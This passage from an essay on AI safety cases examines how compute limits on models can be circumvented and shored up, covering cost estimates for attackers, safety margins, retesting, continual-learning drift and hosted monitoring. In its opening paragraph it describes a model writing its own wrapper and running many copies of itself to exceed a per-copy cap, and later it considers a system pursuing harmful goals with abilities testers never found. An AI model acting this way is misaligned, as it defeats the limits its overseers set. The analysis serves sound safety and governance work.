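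If the company lets the model run code and call copies of itself, "nobody who can reach the system" must include the system itself. It could write its own loop, and the code could be short. The scaffold with which Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% on software tasks had only about a hundred lines of Python. Each copy would stay within the cap, but together the copies would use far more computation. A weak model might write a poor wrapper, as GPT-5.4-mini seemed to when it improved less with its own wrappers than with those from stronger models. To limit this kind of workaround, the company could count every copy's tokens toward one total and block access to outside computers.

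Testers usually try to match human attackers, but that standard doesn't work for a system acting on its own. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a system with harmful goals might use abilities that no human tester had elicited. A developer could reply that the system has no such goals, but that is a trustworthiness argument, which the inability argument was meant to avoid.

### What a limit still achieves

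A limit can be useful even if it can be broken. In the example, the unlimited model costs about 75 cents per attempt at the same price per token, so a successful attack costs $1.50 on average. With the limited model, it costs $200. This would hardly deter someone with a single valuable target, but it would raise the cost of attacking 10,000 different programs from $15,000 to $2 million. The cost depends heavily on the limited model's success rate. If it succeeded once in two million requests, a single successful attack would cost $200,000.

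The value of a spending limit also depends on the task. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that success on Cybench, a set of offensive security puzzles, rose unevenly with the money and tokens available for each task. On a benchmark of defensive investigations, Claude Opus 4.8 got the highest score at a relatively low cost, and more expensive runs did not necessarily do better. A limit might therefore hold back some attackers more than defenders, but two benchmarks are too few to establish a general rule.

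Limits also stop people who lack the skill to remove them. Barnett and Thiergart think testers can probably outperform amateurs but may not match a state's resources and expertise. They add that a state may have little reason to work hard on a system that isn't much better than its own experts, unless the system makes attacks cheaper or allows more of them. An inability argument could therefore be sound for individuals and small groups even if it fails for governments. McFadyen and colleagues similarly suggest that evaluators report results at both small and large budgets, since the small-budget results show what people with few resources could do.

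Unlike failed tests, a designed limit can also help a safety case explain what prevents *X*. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (*Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026) criticize AI safety cases that rely mainly on tests of a finished system. They note that an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, not only because it didn't crash in tests. They propose that developers document such decisions from the start and update the safety case until they retire the system. A developer who chose a compute limit for safety could document how it prevents *X*, and testers could then look for ways around it.

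### Safety margins

One way to repair an inability argument is to require a large gap between what a system can do and what would be dangerous. Clymer and colleagues suggest measuring this gap with a series of easier versions of the dangerous task. If the system can complete only the easiest, a modest improvement in scaffolding probably won't make it dangerous. The 2024 template by Goemans and colleagues uses cautious thresholds for the same purpose, because attackers may keep their best methods secret or have private training data.

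A safety margin works only if it is larger than future capability gains. Naptime's scaffold raised GPT-4 Turbo's score by 66 percentage points, more than many developers would have allowed for. Barnett and Thiergart also question whether easier abilities always appear well before dangerous ones, since a single improvement might bring out both at once.

For a compute limit, a developer could express the margin in tokens, for example by testing at a hundred times the number an attacker could use. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, the test has not reached the point where more computation stops helping. A flat score is harder to interpret because turn limits, poor handling of long texts or a learned cap can cause it. If the cause is a learned cap, the score does not show how much ability further training could restore. The developer would learn more by running the same test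 on the original model without the cap, which shows how much ability an attacker would gain by undoing the limit completely.

Forecasts could help set the margin. Goemans and colleagues (2026) consider inference gains the most promising to forecast, because researchers have begun to find regular relationships between run-time computation and performance. They think systems gains are harder to extrapolate. Even the current level of asset gains is difficult to measure.

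### Retesting after release

A developer can also treat the argument as temporary by following new research and AI agent leaderboards, repeating its tests when someone publishes a better wrapper, and withdrawing the system if it comes close to *X*. The 2024 template includes an emergency protocol for taking a system offline and lists two ways this could fail: harm might happen faster than the developer can respond, and a company has strong incentives not to withdraw a successful product.

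Retesting works only if the developer still controls the weights. It also assumes that testers learn about a new method before an attacker does much with it, which is plausible for published wrappers but not for private ones.

These arguments also assume that the model doesn't change between tests. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) explains that this holds for current language models, whose weights stay fixed between updates, but would not hold for a model that kept learning from its users. Such a model might gradually lose a learned limit if users preferred its longer answers. The initiative suggests setting a maximum distance between the deployed model and the tested one, retesting automatically if the model drifts further, and logging what it learns. It acknowledges that nobody has fully developed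 these measures.

### Keeping the system on the provider's computers

If the provider never releases the weights, it can enforce a cap on every request, limit each customer's total use and switch the system off. These measures address many of the problems in the four-level example, but they turn the inability argument into a control argument, in which the provider must show that customers cannot get around its restrictions.

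The protection that hosting provides depends on the weights remaining secret. Barnett and Thiergart cite experts who believe that determined states could steal the weights of frontier models. A thief could then remove the provider's limits. The protection also depends on the provider recognizing when many requests belong to one project. The reported distillation campaigns used thousands of fraudulent accounts, which suggests that this is difficult.

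When customers run a model themselves on rented computers, the cloud company would have to do the monitoring. Goemans and colleagues discuss checking customers' identities, scanning some activity for signs of misuse, and looking for unusual patterns of computation. The last could catch a harmful task that needs exceptionally heavy computation, such as a large search for software flaws. But they doubt that such tasks would always stand out from legitimate work, and they expect legal and commercial obstacles to monitoring at the necessary scale. A cloud company also can't see what happens on a customer's own hardware.
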